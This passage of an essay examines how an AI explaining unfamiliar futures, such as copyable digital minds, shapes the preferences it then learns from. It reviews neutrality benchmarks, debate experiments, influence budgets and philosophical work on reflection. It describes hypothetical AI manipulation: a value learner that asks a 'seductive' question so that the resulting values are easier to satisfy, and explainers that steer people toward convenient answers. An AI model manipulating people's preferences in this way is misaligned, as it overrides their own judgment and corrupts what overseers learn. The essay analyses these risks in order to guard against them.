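The companies also use AI models as graders. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked its grades against those of other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. This is a sign of consistency, as Anthropic says, but graders that agree can all miss the same bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that when both sides got a helpful answer but one answer was noticeably clearer and more persuasive, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair, while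 Claude failed it. Claude's stricter standard seems right for a briefing, because an accurate explanation can still change people's answers by being clearer or more persuasive about one side.

### Steering people away from odd values

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to preference shaping. It uses simulated user messages to measure how far chatbots support people's control over their own lives. In one of its six parts, Avoid Value Manipulation, each of 500 messages comes from a simulated user who states a very unusual value and faces a choice between it and a conventional benefit. For example, a user might prefer a job whose salary is a palindrome to one that pays more. The chatbot loses points if it steers the user towards the money instead of accepting the value and helping the user act on it.

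The 25 models scored 42.1% on average, which is low but still the highest average for any of the benchmark's six parts. Meta's models scored 56.2% and xAI's 52.0%. Anthropic's scored 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, although they did best on the benchmark as a whole.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether their grading was stable by changing the wording of the instructions to the grader, OpenAI's o3, and the order of the grading criteria and examples. The scores barely changed, with agreement of about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between o3 and the average of several human graders was lower, at 0.58, but individual humans agreed with the average of the others even less, at 0.32. People evidently don't share a clear idea of what counts as supporting someone's agency.

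The benchmark's results are hard to apply to briefings. Its users arrive with a definite value, while someone new to digital minds may have no such value for the chatbot to respect or override. Pointing out the higher salary could also be good advice. Sturgeon and colleagues chose unusual values to avoid triggering the models' safety filters, and they warn against treating the scores as a target.

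Together, though, the two sets of results show that a model can do well on one test of neutrality and badly on another. Meta's Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but Meta's models came first at leaving odd values alone. Anthropic's models did well on even-handedness and worst at leaving odd values alone. A developer could therefore support a claim that its explainer is "neutral" by choosing a test that favors it.

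### A slant that every explainer shares

If people give different answers depending on which independent explainer they used, at least one explainer is influencing them. Matching answers don't show that the explainers are neutral, because they may all lean the same way. In the thinking-partner experiment, all three chatbots moved people's values in the same direction, so comparing only the chatbots would have found little difference. The experiment detected the shift only because another group read a fixed text, which may itself have been slanted.

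Answers can be stable and still depend on an assumption that every version of a briefing shares. Suppose every briefing on copying assumes that human governments will write the rules. Support for free copying might stay at 49% even if researchers reversed the order, swapped the analogies and hired ten teams of explainers. Adding an explainer from an unusual source, such as a critic who rejects the whole question, might expose the assumption, but no number of tests can show that no unexamined assumption remains.

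Someone also has to choose which positions a briefing should balance. In the Dutch research, whether people read about six kinds of carbon capture or seven ways of cutting emissions probably changed the grades they gave, and a committee could have checked every sentence of either text without noticing. Anthropic's test mostly uses current American political disputes and gives each topic equal weight. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* also questions the company's idea of neutrality, arguing that training Claude to respect traditional values and institutions brings it into line with current political demands in the United States.

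The writer of a briefing on digital minds largely has to invent the list of positions to cover, whereas in politics parties and voters supply a rough one. The briefing might balance free copying against licensing, or it might also include a ban, or the view that nobody should build such minds at all. Licensing is the strict option on the first list but a compromise on the longer ones, where people who like compromises may choose it for that reason alone.

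## How can elicitation be designed to limit the explainer's influence?

No test can prove that a briefing is free of hidden assumptions, so designers also need ways to limit the harm a slanted one can do. Armstrong's proposals reduce how much the AI says, or how much depends on the answer. Other designs change who explains, or cap how far the explanation may shift people's views.

### Short questions

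One-step hypotheticals are meant to leave people almost unchanged. *One-step hypothetical preferences* adds that the AI should ask within a short period, and that its question should be the first intervention in that period. This stops an AI from leading someone through a series of questions in which each prepares them for the next.

Some preferences could defeat the limit on length. Suppose someone has the preference "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it". An AI that respected this preference could present long theories. Armstrong's agenda therefore includes a conditional preference only if its condition can be met by a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person.

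The AI can still choose which short question to ask. *The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* describes a hypothetical AI that can ask either a "seductive" question or a dull one. If the AI assumes that people are rational, it can explain their different responses by supposing that their values depend on which question it asked. It could then ask the seductive question because the resulting values are easier to satisfy, even if they involve killing.

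Short questions also produce little data, as Armstrong's violin example showed. A question short enough to limit the explainer's influence may not have room to explain free copying.

### Less weight for extreme cases

Armstrong would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, or equivalently treat them as more uncertain. A slanted briefing then does less damage. The lower weight applies even to people who are completely sure of their view, so the designer partly overrides them.

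Discounting the scores people give after a briefing leaves some of the briefing's influence in place. If the learner multiplies a person's scores for free copying and for licensing by 0.2, the option the briefing favoured still ranks first. The discount makes a difference only when the learner weighs these scores against more familiar preferences, such as a wish for fair elections.

### Avoiding ambiguous futures

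*By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, another of Armstrong's posts, goes further by proposing an automatic penalty for situations where the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer apply. He would rather have robots without consciousness than conscious beings bred to enjoy slavery, which avoids having to decide whether freeing a willing slave is a kindness. Similarly, he prefers meat grown in vats to animals that want to be eaten.

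The penalty is for moral ambiguity, not strangeness alone. Armstrong would avoid the world of very lossy copies because human flourishing may already have been lost there. He sees no need to avoid a world with spaceships and uploaded minds but present-day morality, which is basically "today's world - with lasers!".

Somebody still has to decide which kind of world a proposal would create, and a briefing can influence that decision. For example, free copying of minds may seem to create a world like today's with more advanced technology if the briefing compares copies to immigrants, but the kind of world it would create looks less clear if the briefing explains that a copy could be a child, a duplicate and a voter at once.

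One objection is that this rule favours the status quo and could exclude good futures. Armstrong admits the bias but argues that people should be prudent about what their values are and reckless, if at all, only in pursuing them. Other preferences can also override the penalty, which is only a starting point. He notes that the old connotations of sexuality already no longer all go together, and that people who want to respect their own process of reflection might be fine with the result.

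A commenter reversed the situation by asking whether we should change happy servants who already exist and can't conceive of freedom. If we would neither create them nor change them, we may be favouring whatever exists. Armstrong replied that we might leave such beings as they are and still prefer that nobody had created them. This seems right, since existing beings have wishes about their own future that a change could violate.

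Another commenter gave a reason for caution that doesn't depend on favouring the present. An AI that is good at maximising will bring about whichever future it rates highest, so it acts on its overestimates, while an underestimate only makes it miss an opportunity. Suppose ten unfamiliar futures are all as good as the present, and the AI's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the one it rates highest will seem about 15 points better than the present.

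This is a good reason to distrust futures that look wonderful, but it doesn't justify a penalty on every unfamiliar future, because one that looks terrible may be better than it seems. The commenter added that a learner that tracks its uncertainty wouldn't need a separate penalty. Any penalty beyond that correction is a preference for the present, which has a downside. For example, a lossy copy might be the only alternative to death for someone who is dying.

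Avoiding unfamiliar options may also be impossible. A reader of a related series of posts observed that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past. For example, if no law mentions digital minds, doing nothing allows anyone with enough hardware to copy them, and preventing that would require a new law.

### Separating the explainer from the learner

If one system writes the briefing and another learns from the answers, the developer can reward the explainer without reference to what people end up preferring. This removes the incentive to steer people, although the explainer may still have a slant from training.

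The developer can also reintroduce the incentive to steer readers. Suppose a company tries ten explainers and keeps the one whose readers give the answers most convenient for the company. The company has then selected for steering, even though none of the ten was designed to steer anyone. To prevent this, someone other than the learner's developer could choose the explainer, or the company could commit to one before seeing any answers.

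Hiding people's responses from the explainer makes teaching harder, because a good explainer needs to notice confusion. One compromise is to show the explainer people's scores on a factual quiz but not their preferences. It could then see that readers had misunderstood the voting rules without learning which briefing made them favour free copying. The quiz would have to cover the inconvenient facts too, or the explainer would have no incentive to teach them.

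### Fixing the briefing in advance

A developer can also give everyone the same text, written before the first interview. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the actions an AI chooses from the "interaction structure" that designers and institutions control, meaning how information is presented and how questions are asked. Fixing the text in advance makes the explanation part of that structure. The AI can no longer tailor it to the listener or keep explaining until the listener gives an answer that suits its goal, and critics can inspect what everyone read. The counterfactual remedy goes further by tying the AI's goal to such a text even if the AI later says something else.

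However, any slant in the fixed text reaches everyone. It also leaves participants' questions unanswered, and correcting a mistake halfway through the interviews would make the earlier and later answers hard to compare. Researchers could publish numbered versions and revise the text only between rounds of interviews.

### Letting people ask their own questions

If people choose the questions, the explainer has less control over which topics come up. The questions also show what people care about before they have heard much. But people can't ask about things they have never thought of, and the explainer still controls the answers. An interviewer could show each person a fixed list of questions that others have asked, although whoever compiles the list would have some influence.

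Letting people ask questions seems to protect them only weakly from an explainer who is set on persuading them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and then question a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned side. People who started with the right answer still had it at the end of only 49.3% of the sessions in which the adviser argued against it.

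### Several explainers and opposed debaters

Using explainers from several developers limits any one company's slant, but takes longer to read and doesn't remove any slant the explainers share. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them, gives the explainers a reason to disagree. If one left out the elections, its opponent would have good reason to mention them.

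The COVID-19 experiment compared debate with the single adviser. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views on the disease and half sceptical, completed 448 sessions of each kind. GPT-4o played all the AI roles.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The unfamiliar topics make the study closer to a briefing on digital minds. People picked one of two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and picked again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

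| Subject | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | Two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, and a single adviser didn't. The second result is less certain than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, about 100 in each, so the final 9-point difference between the formats has a margin of error of about 14 points. They say the benefit carried over to a related claim that wasn't debated, but the rise in accuracy on that claim, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

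According to one review, earlier studies of debate had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, it did not consistently work better than having judges answer directly. One study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer.

That condition is a problem for questions of value. Every claim in these two experiments had a correct answer, which the researchers used to score people's judgments. The question of whether digital minds should be free to copy themselves may have no established answer, so nobody can check whether a debate brought people closer to the truth or whether the debaters know better than the judge. The more persuasive side might win for reasons unrelated to the merits of its position.

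Research on debates between language models suggests two such reasons. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro and colleagues, 2025) used 300 subjective questions, including moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. The judge was also a language model, so people might respond differently. If people respond the same way, a debate between two copies of one model gives an advantage to the side that the model already favours. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had three models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, and reports that whether they answered at the same time or in turn affected their moral judgments. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had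 found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

In the COVID-19 experiment, people switched answers in 24% to 28% of debates, compared with 35% to 38% of sessions with a single adviser, although the difference was statistically significant only for people with mainstream views. This finding doesn't depend on who was right, so debate may still reduce an explainer's influence on questions of value, even when nobody can say which answer is right.

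Debate takes time. Each COVID-19 session took about 11 minutes and covered a single claim. A two-sided debate also presents only two positions, so if one debater defends free copying and the other defends licensing, nobody argues for a ban. Debate seems most useful for the factual parts of a briefing, such as whether copies could swing an election, and for raising objections that readers wouldn't have thought of.

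### A budget for influence

A proposal posted in July 2026 accepts that an AI will change people's preferences and tries to limit the amount. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran compare the AI's policy *π* with a *reference policy* *π*₀, which represents how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed. If θ*ₜ* is the person's preference state at time *t*, the divergence between the two policies is

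Δ(*t*) = *d*(E*_π*[θ*ₜ*], E*_π*₀[θ*ₜ*])

Here E is the average over everything that might happen under a policy, and *d* is some measure of distance. An acceptable policy must meet two limits:

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*  and  Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ*_max for every *t*

*δ*_max limits the shift at each step and *B* limits the total across steps, so a small shift can be acceptable if it is brief but not if it lasts. Suppose someone's support for free copying would be 50 out of 100 under the reference policy, but is 54 after the AI's conversations. If *δ*_max is 5 and *B* is 30, this 4-point shift is within the limit for each step. Over three steps it uses 12 points of the budget, but over ten steps it adds up to 40 and exceeds it.

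Kanwal and Tran intend the limit per step to control the speed of change, but it caps the distance from the reference at each moment, so an AI could still move someone by the full 5 points at once. The formulas also use averages, which hide some influence. A conversation equally likely to move a person 30 points up or 30 points down has a divergence of zero.

Choosing the reference *π*₀ is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and otherwise leave the choice open. Minimal intervention is a meaningful reference for Bob, but someone who has never heard of digital minds has no existing view to measure influence against, so the reference has to include an explanation.

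In the invented four-briefing experiment, support for free copying was 62% and 55% after the two comparisons with children, and 41% and 38% after the two comparisons with software. Suppose an AI may move average support by at most 10 points from the reference:

| Reference policy | Support under it | Briefings the AI may use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with children, benefits first | 62% | Only the two comparisons with children |
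| Comparison with software, risks first | 38% | Only the two comparisons with software |
| One of the four at random | 49% | Children with risks first, or software with benefits first |

The limit is the same in each row, but which briefings are acceptable depends on the choice of reference. A stricter limit wouldn't help, because it would only keep the AI closer to the views the reference briefing produces. On a familiar subject, most reasonable references would lead to similar views, so the choice would matter much less.

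Kanwal and Tran also propose that an AI should not, in expectation, increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. One-sided evidence can pass this test, as in the earlier example with two overrated options, where more accurate beliefs led to a worse choice. A strict budget can also block useful teaching, since correcting a serious mistake may require a large change of mind.

### Recording answers by briefing

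Every design needs someone to choose an explanation, but the learner can at least record that choice by storing each answer with the date, the explainer and the briefing that preceded it. It would then report the result for free copying as "38% to 62%, depending on the briefing" instead of 49%.

Armstrong describes a similar approach to ambiguous concepts in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose an AI learns from pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", with the label written on the image. If it later sees a smiling face marked "sad", it should generate several possible interpretations of its goal, including one based on the face and another based on the text. A learner could likewise keep one candidate preference based on treating copies as children and another based on treating them as software.

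Recording the range of views people give after different briefings doesn't reduce the influence of any briefing, but it stops the AI system from mistaking that influence for a settled preference. This method requires many more participants than a single survey. It also describes groups better than individuals, because a person who has read the first briefing can't read the second without being influenced by the first.

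If support for a policy stays between 70% and 78% whichever briefing people read, the choice of briefing probably doesn't matter much, unless all the briefings share a slant. If the range across briefings crosses 50%, decision-makers should find out why. In the four-briefing experiment, the analogy made a 19-point difference, so a parliament should openly debate whether a copy is more like a child or a program, instead of leaving the briefing's author to decide.

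The decision-maker could also compare several policies across all the briefings. These figures are again invented:

| Policy | Lowest support | Highest support |
|---|---|---|
| Free copying | 38% | 62% |
| Licensing | 44% | 57% |
| A five-year cap on copies, then a review | 54% | 60% |

Only the temporary cap has majority support after every briefing, although free copying has the highest single figure in the table. The cap also leaves the question open for people who will know more, which follows Kanwal and Tran's advice to preserve people's options when their preferences are uncertain. The present law should have its own row in the table, or it will be kept by default whenever results differ between briefings.

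Choosing the policy with the highest minimum support gives power to whoever writes the briefings. An opponent of the cap could add a briefing alarming enough to push support for the cap below 44%, and licensing would win. So the organisers would have to settle the list of briefings before collecting any answers.

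## Does more reflection make the answers more trustworthy?

A temporary cap on copying, with a review after five years, makes most sense if people will judge better after more time to think. Most people assume they will. When Armstrong wrote that one question about a violin would taint a person's later answers, a commenter objected that longer thought usually makes opinions more valid. If that also holds for digital minds, a slanted first briefing does little lasting harm, because people can overcome its influence with further thought.

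### The case for reflection

Reflection can correct mistakes of fact. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004), an early essay on what a very powerful AI should aim for, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request but disappoint him. If Fred learned where the diamond was, he would change his request and agree at once that the new one was right. Someone might likewise support free copying only because they assume that copies can't vote.

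Reflection also exposes inconsistency. Someone may believe that every person should have a vote, that a copied mind is a person, that digital minds should be free to copy themselves, and that nobody should be able to win an election by manufacturing voters. Each belief sounds reasonable alone, and it may take a while to notice that no law could satisfy all four. People who hear arguments months apart may also not weigh them against each other until they sit down to reflect.

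First reactions have often been wrong, too. Yudkowsky points out that even most abolitionists in America in 1800 would have been repulsed by interracial marriage. An AI that recorded their preferences and acted on them forever would have preserved that revulsion.

Careful reflection aims at what John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person has adjusted their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Someone with the four beliefs about copying might reach it by deciding that a copy should wait eighteen years for a vote, and then checking whether that rule gives acceptable results in other cases.

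Yudkowsky wanted an AI to predict where such a process would lead, including what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. He called the result *coherent extrapolated volition*. "Coherent" means that the AI would act only where the predicted wishes of many people largely agree. He expected knowledge to increase agreement, since many disputes come from different guesses about facts or from poor reasoning. He also thought that hatred cancels out across people, because two nations that hate each other have conflicting wishes, while goodwill adds up, because people who care about both nations want compatible things.

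The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that people do this thinking themselves, in a *long reflection*. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to debate what future it wants before doing anything irreversible.

These proposals treat people's *idealised preferences*, meaning what they would want after more information, thought or reflection, as a better guide than what they want now. It is easy to see why with Fred's boxes, because the diamond was in box B no matter who told him about it, so every honest informant would have led him to make the same request.

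### Where the new concepts come from

Yudkowsky also gives Fred a harder question, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and has to say what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expected that versions of Fred in slightly different histories would probably design different AIs.

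*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly compares a forager who wants hunting success with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large, randomly filled grid in Conway's Game of Life could end up with every cell off. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. Nobody could uncover the scientist's wish in the forager by correcting the forager's mistakes. The forager would first have to learn what a computer is, and someone would have to choose how to teach him.

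People who hear about digital minds for the first time are in the forager's position, with an AI as the teacher. The objection to relying on reflection then goes like this:

1. To reflect on an unfamiliar future, people need concepts that they don't yet have.
2. When an AI explains that future, it supplies many of those concepts.
3. Different accurate supplies of concepts can lead people to different conclusions, even after long reflection.
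4. So the length of someone's reflection is not, by itself, evidence that their conclusion has improved.

The first premise is clearly true of copying but less clearly true of life without necessary work. Whether the second is true depends on how much people learn from other sources.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the hardest to test. Experiments have shown that accurate presentations can change people's answers, but they measured the answers minutes or weeks later, so they can't show what people would think after years of reflection. The earlier example of two overrated options still gives one reason to take the premise seriously. Evidence about only one option led a person to choose the worse one. Neither longer thought nor a million more observations of the option they had evidence about would have corrected the choice, because they would still have had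 no evidence about the other.

Reflection may often help. Two groups with different explainers could both understand copying far better than they did at the start and still disagree about the law. But someone who knows only that a group reflected for a year can't tell whether its members learned something or their views just drifted.

### Ten small shifts

Small influences can add up over a long process. Suppose half of a group supports free copying, and the group then receives ten briefings that each shift support by 2 percentage points. If all ten shift it in the same direction, support moves from 50% to either 70% or 30%.

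If each briefing is equally likely to push either way, independently of the others, most of the shifts cancel out. The total then has a standard deviation of

2 × √10 ≈ 6 points

and about one time in three support ends up 8 points or more from where it began. The gap between the two cases widens as the process gets longer. After twenty briefings, shifts in one direction add up to 40 points, while random ones typically add up to about 9.

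These figures assume that shifts add up and don't fade. If half of the accumulated shift disappears before each new briefing, ten briefings that push in the same direction produce 2 + 1 + 1/2 + …, which never exceeds 4 points. The evidence on how long an AI's influence lasts is too mixed to tell which assumption is more accurate. Shifts would also shrink once the people who are easiest to persuade had changed their views.

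Researchers who checked each briefing separately would probably miss the problem. They would need about 10,000 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift when support is near 50%.

Several briefings might push in the same direction because the explainer gains from one answer, or because one system wrote them all with the same assumptions. Removing the incentive to steer addresses only the first cause. Armstrong's *Values determined by “stopping” properties* observes that if developers stop an AI from manipulating a process of extrapolation, they replace a targeted process with a random walk. In the example, that would reduce the typical shift from 20 points to about 6, but the remaining 6 points would have nothing to do with whether free copying is a good idea.

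### What if people knew everything?

One way to resist the third premise is to make the reflection complete. If people eventually received every fact and argument, it might no longer matter who briefed them first.

Several philosophers have built theories of a good life on this idea. Peter Railton, quoted in Loeb (1995), holds that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Richard Brandt similarly proposes that a desire is rational only if it would survive as much criticism by facts and logic as possible. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critic of such theories, uses the term "Ideal Advisor" for the fully informed self whose recommendations define what is good for the actual person.

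Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, examines Brandt's version, which asks people to consider all the relevant information available. Any such requirement runs into the problem that the same facts can be presented in many ways, such as through the old baker who still wakes at four or through a general remark about older workers' sense of purpose. Even if the reader gets both versions, someone still has to decide how many bakers to describe, in how much detail, and whether they come before or after the people who love their free time. Railton's word "vividly" makes this harder, since no fact about the world determines how vivid a description of it should be.

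It is also doubtful that one person could know what very different lives are like well enough to compare them. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view", from which one person could take in every perspective they would have in each of their possible lives. But someone who remembered living for a century as a digital mind could no longer experience an ordinary human life as a person who had known nothing else would. If they lived the lives one after another, each would change how the next one felt, and forgetting each life before starting the next would leave them with nothing to compare.

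A fully informed being might also lose the ability to care about what people care about. Murphy (1999) quotes the philosopher David Sobel's argument that the limits these theories remove are basic to how people value things. Parents may treasure an afternoon with a small child partly because they can't repeat it or be in two places at once. An adviser who could do both might regard the afternoon as one of thousands.

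Even a coherent adviser might have no authority over the person it advises. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu explains one of Rosati's reasons for thinking so, which is that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations, but people can have conflicting ideals about who they want to become. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are themselves part of a person's motivations, so an adviser can take them into account. That reply works for someone who already has a relevant ideal. But a person who has never heard of digital minds may have no ideal about what kind of person to be toward them, and the briefing could then supply the ideal as well as the facts.

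Choosing how to reflect also involves a circularity. Facts alone don't determine how much weight to give intuitions against general principles, or when a person has thought enough. People's present opinions on these questions may conflict or be mistaken. Using the opinions they would have after reflection requires already having chosen a way of reflecting, and people could end up approving of even a slanted one.

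Yudkowsky saw part of this difficulty. He wrote that different reasonable starting definitions of what people "want" might lead to different stable endpoints or to nearly the same one. He was willing to accept several endpoints as long as each produced a good world to live in. That may be acceptable for a whole civilisation's future, but it doesn't help a parliament choose between free copying and licensing if one endpoint favours free copying and another favours licensing.

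### Where the process stops

Armstrong objects that extrapolation usually defines success by where it stops. His examples include people so absorbed in pleasure that they no longer want anything else, and uploaded minds that hand over one task after another for efficiency until nobody is left to object. Both outcomes are stable because nobody involved wants further change. The rule "reflect until you no longer want to revise your view" would therefore allow either one, since it ignores the starting point and the route.

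He illustrates the danger with a game in which two players repeatedly undercut each other. In the traveller's dilemma, a game of this type, each player starts by naming 100. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the higher one pays 2 to the other. If one player drops to 99, that player gets 101 and the other gets 97. The other can then get 100 by dropping to 98. Each move benefits the player who makes it, but the players stop only when both have named 0 and receive nothing.

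People exploring a possible future could lose an objection in much the same way. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* warns that someone exploring a future world may become so enamoured of it that they overwrite their objections, and that people seldom recover something of value once they have lost it. After a month of imagining life as a digital mind, a person might stop caring that a copy isn't the original. They could have seen through a confusion or lost a valid concern.

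Rules against coercion may not prevent this. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks what happens if a pleasant ten-minute conversation and brainwashing turn out to be the same. No human can currently overwhelm most people in ten minutes of friendly talk, so society has never needed a rule against it. A long reflection with a persuasive AI would contain thousands of such conversations.

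Armstrong would therefore tie the outcome to the starting point by penalising extrapolated values that end up too far from it. That requires a measure of distance. A comment in the discussion of *Values determined by “stopping” properties* suggests

*d*(*U*, *V*) = *E*_U(*U*) − *E*_V(*U*)

where *E*_U(*U*) is how well things are expected to go, judged by values *U*, if an AI maximises *U*, and *E*_V(*U*) is how well they go by the same standard if it maximises *V* instead. Suppose a person's starting values give licensing 10 and free copying 4, and the values they have after a year of briefings give free copying 10 and licensing 9. The distance from the old values to the new ones is 10 − 4 = 6, but the distance back is only 10 − 9 = 1. Someone who has changed may honestly see little at stake in a change that their earlier self would have considered a serious loss.

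People may be comfortable with some very unfamiliar futures. Another commenter said it would be fine if their descendants had no literature, democracy or even human bodies, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much.

Yudkowsky's example of America in 1800 is the strongest argument against tying people's later views to their starting ones. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and expects that something about any greatly improved future would horrify people today. Armstrong answers that people should be able to tell now that a good future is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. But in 1800, a strict version of that test would have ruled out changes that were good. A penalty for moving away from starting views, which strong reasons could outweigh, seems safer than a veto or no tie at all. Most people have no earlier view about copying digital minds,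 so in that case the penalty could protect older values such as opposition to cruelty.

### Forgetting the first briefing

Longer reflection may well reduce people's dependence on whatever they heard first, but it can leave them dependent on what they heard most recently. When half of the shift fades each time in the accumulation example, the first briefing contributes only about 0.004 points by the end of the tenth, while the last two contribute 3 of the roughly 4 points that remain. If the same AI gives all ten briefings, its influence therefore persists even as the effect of each briefing fades.

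The commenter's point about longer thought is much stronger when people think between briefings or after the last one. Under the same assumption, a gap five times as long as the interval between briefings would shrink a 4-point shift to about an eighth of a point. Shifts that don't fade would remain, including any that came from learning something true.

### When groups agree

Agreement among groups with independent explainers would be better evidence than longer reflection. Suppose five groups reflect for a year, each with a different explainer, and all five end up favouring licensing. If the explainer alone determined each group's answer, and was equally likely to push it either way, all five would agree only 1 time in 16. If reflection led every group to the same answer regardless of the explainer, they would always agree. Agreement among all five is therefore 16 times as likely if reflection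 determines the answer as it is if the explainer does.

This depends on the explainers being independent. If all five learned from the same articles, and each had a 90% chance of leading its group to licensing, the groups would agree 59% of the time even if the explainers completely determined their answers. The result would then favour the second explanation by only about 1.7 to 1.

It also matters who counts the groups, because that person could choose which result to report. Yudkowsky would let programmers try about three definitions of what humanity wants before admitting failure, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, but he warns against trying sixteen. By the same measure, an organiser who ran ten courses of reflection and reported the one with the most convenient result would have about 3.3 bits of influence (log₂ 10).

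A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed looking for coherence among all the ways an AI could ask the relevant questions. Armstrong replied that human values are contradictory, especially people's values about their values. If he is right, full agreement may be rare on the questions where it would be most useful. People might also agree because different routes led them into the same trap, as they would if every group ended up in the state of absorbed pleasure. A moral realist would add that five groups can share an error. Still, if groups that started from children, software, immigration and printing all came to reject free copying, and could explain why in terms the others accepted, it would be hard to attribute the result to any one briefing.

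### First reactions are shaped too

A person's first answer isn't neutral either. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong calls a question about a novel situation a "minimum extrapolation", the first tentative step of the longer process Yudkowsky imagined. Answers to such questions still vary with phrasing and timing, and without a briefing they depend on whatever concept comes to mind first.

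The objection to long reflection therefore doesn't justify stopping early. Anyone who defends a quick answer about copying as "unvarnished" needs to explain why a robot from a film is a better source of concepts than an AI. Defending an answer reached after fifty hours of discussion also requires an explanation of what happened in those hours.

### Reflection that depends less on the explainer

The objection applies least to checking facts, provided people can check them without the explainer. How fast somebody can copy a mind doesn't depend on who raised the question, and people who investigate it for longer should get closer to the answer, as Fred would by opening the boxes.

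Reflection can still show people that the four beliefs about votes and copies can't all guide the law, whichever briefing they have read. But there are several ways to restore consistency. People who have read the family briefing may accept a delay before copies vote, while people who have read the software briefing may decide that a copy isn't a person.

Comparing arguments is most trustworthy when the arguments come from rival sources and people supply some of the concepts themselves. Yudkowsky thought that an AI carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. People can't start thinking about digital minds without some explanation, but the explainer could brief them, then withdraw for several weeks while they read critics and talk to each other. The wait would also give temporary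 shifts in their views time to fade.

When an AI guides people's reflection far from their current views, the conclusions may be more useful as warnings than as recommendations. Yudkowsky measures this distance by how hard it would be to explain the final view to the person as they are now. He imagines an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, if a year of reflection left people alarmed about free copying, their alarm could justify a delay even if they struggled to explain it to newcomers, but an equally obscure enthusiasm for copying everyone would not justify doing it. But a slanted explainer can produce alarm as easily as enthusiasm,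 so the delay should be easy to end.

Where people's predicted wishes diverge, Yudkowsky would leave options open and wait for them to decide. A five-year cap on copies leaves more options open than unrestricted copying does. A parliament can easily lift the cap, but once copies exist and some of them vote, it can't undo the copying without harming the copies.
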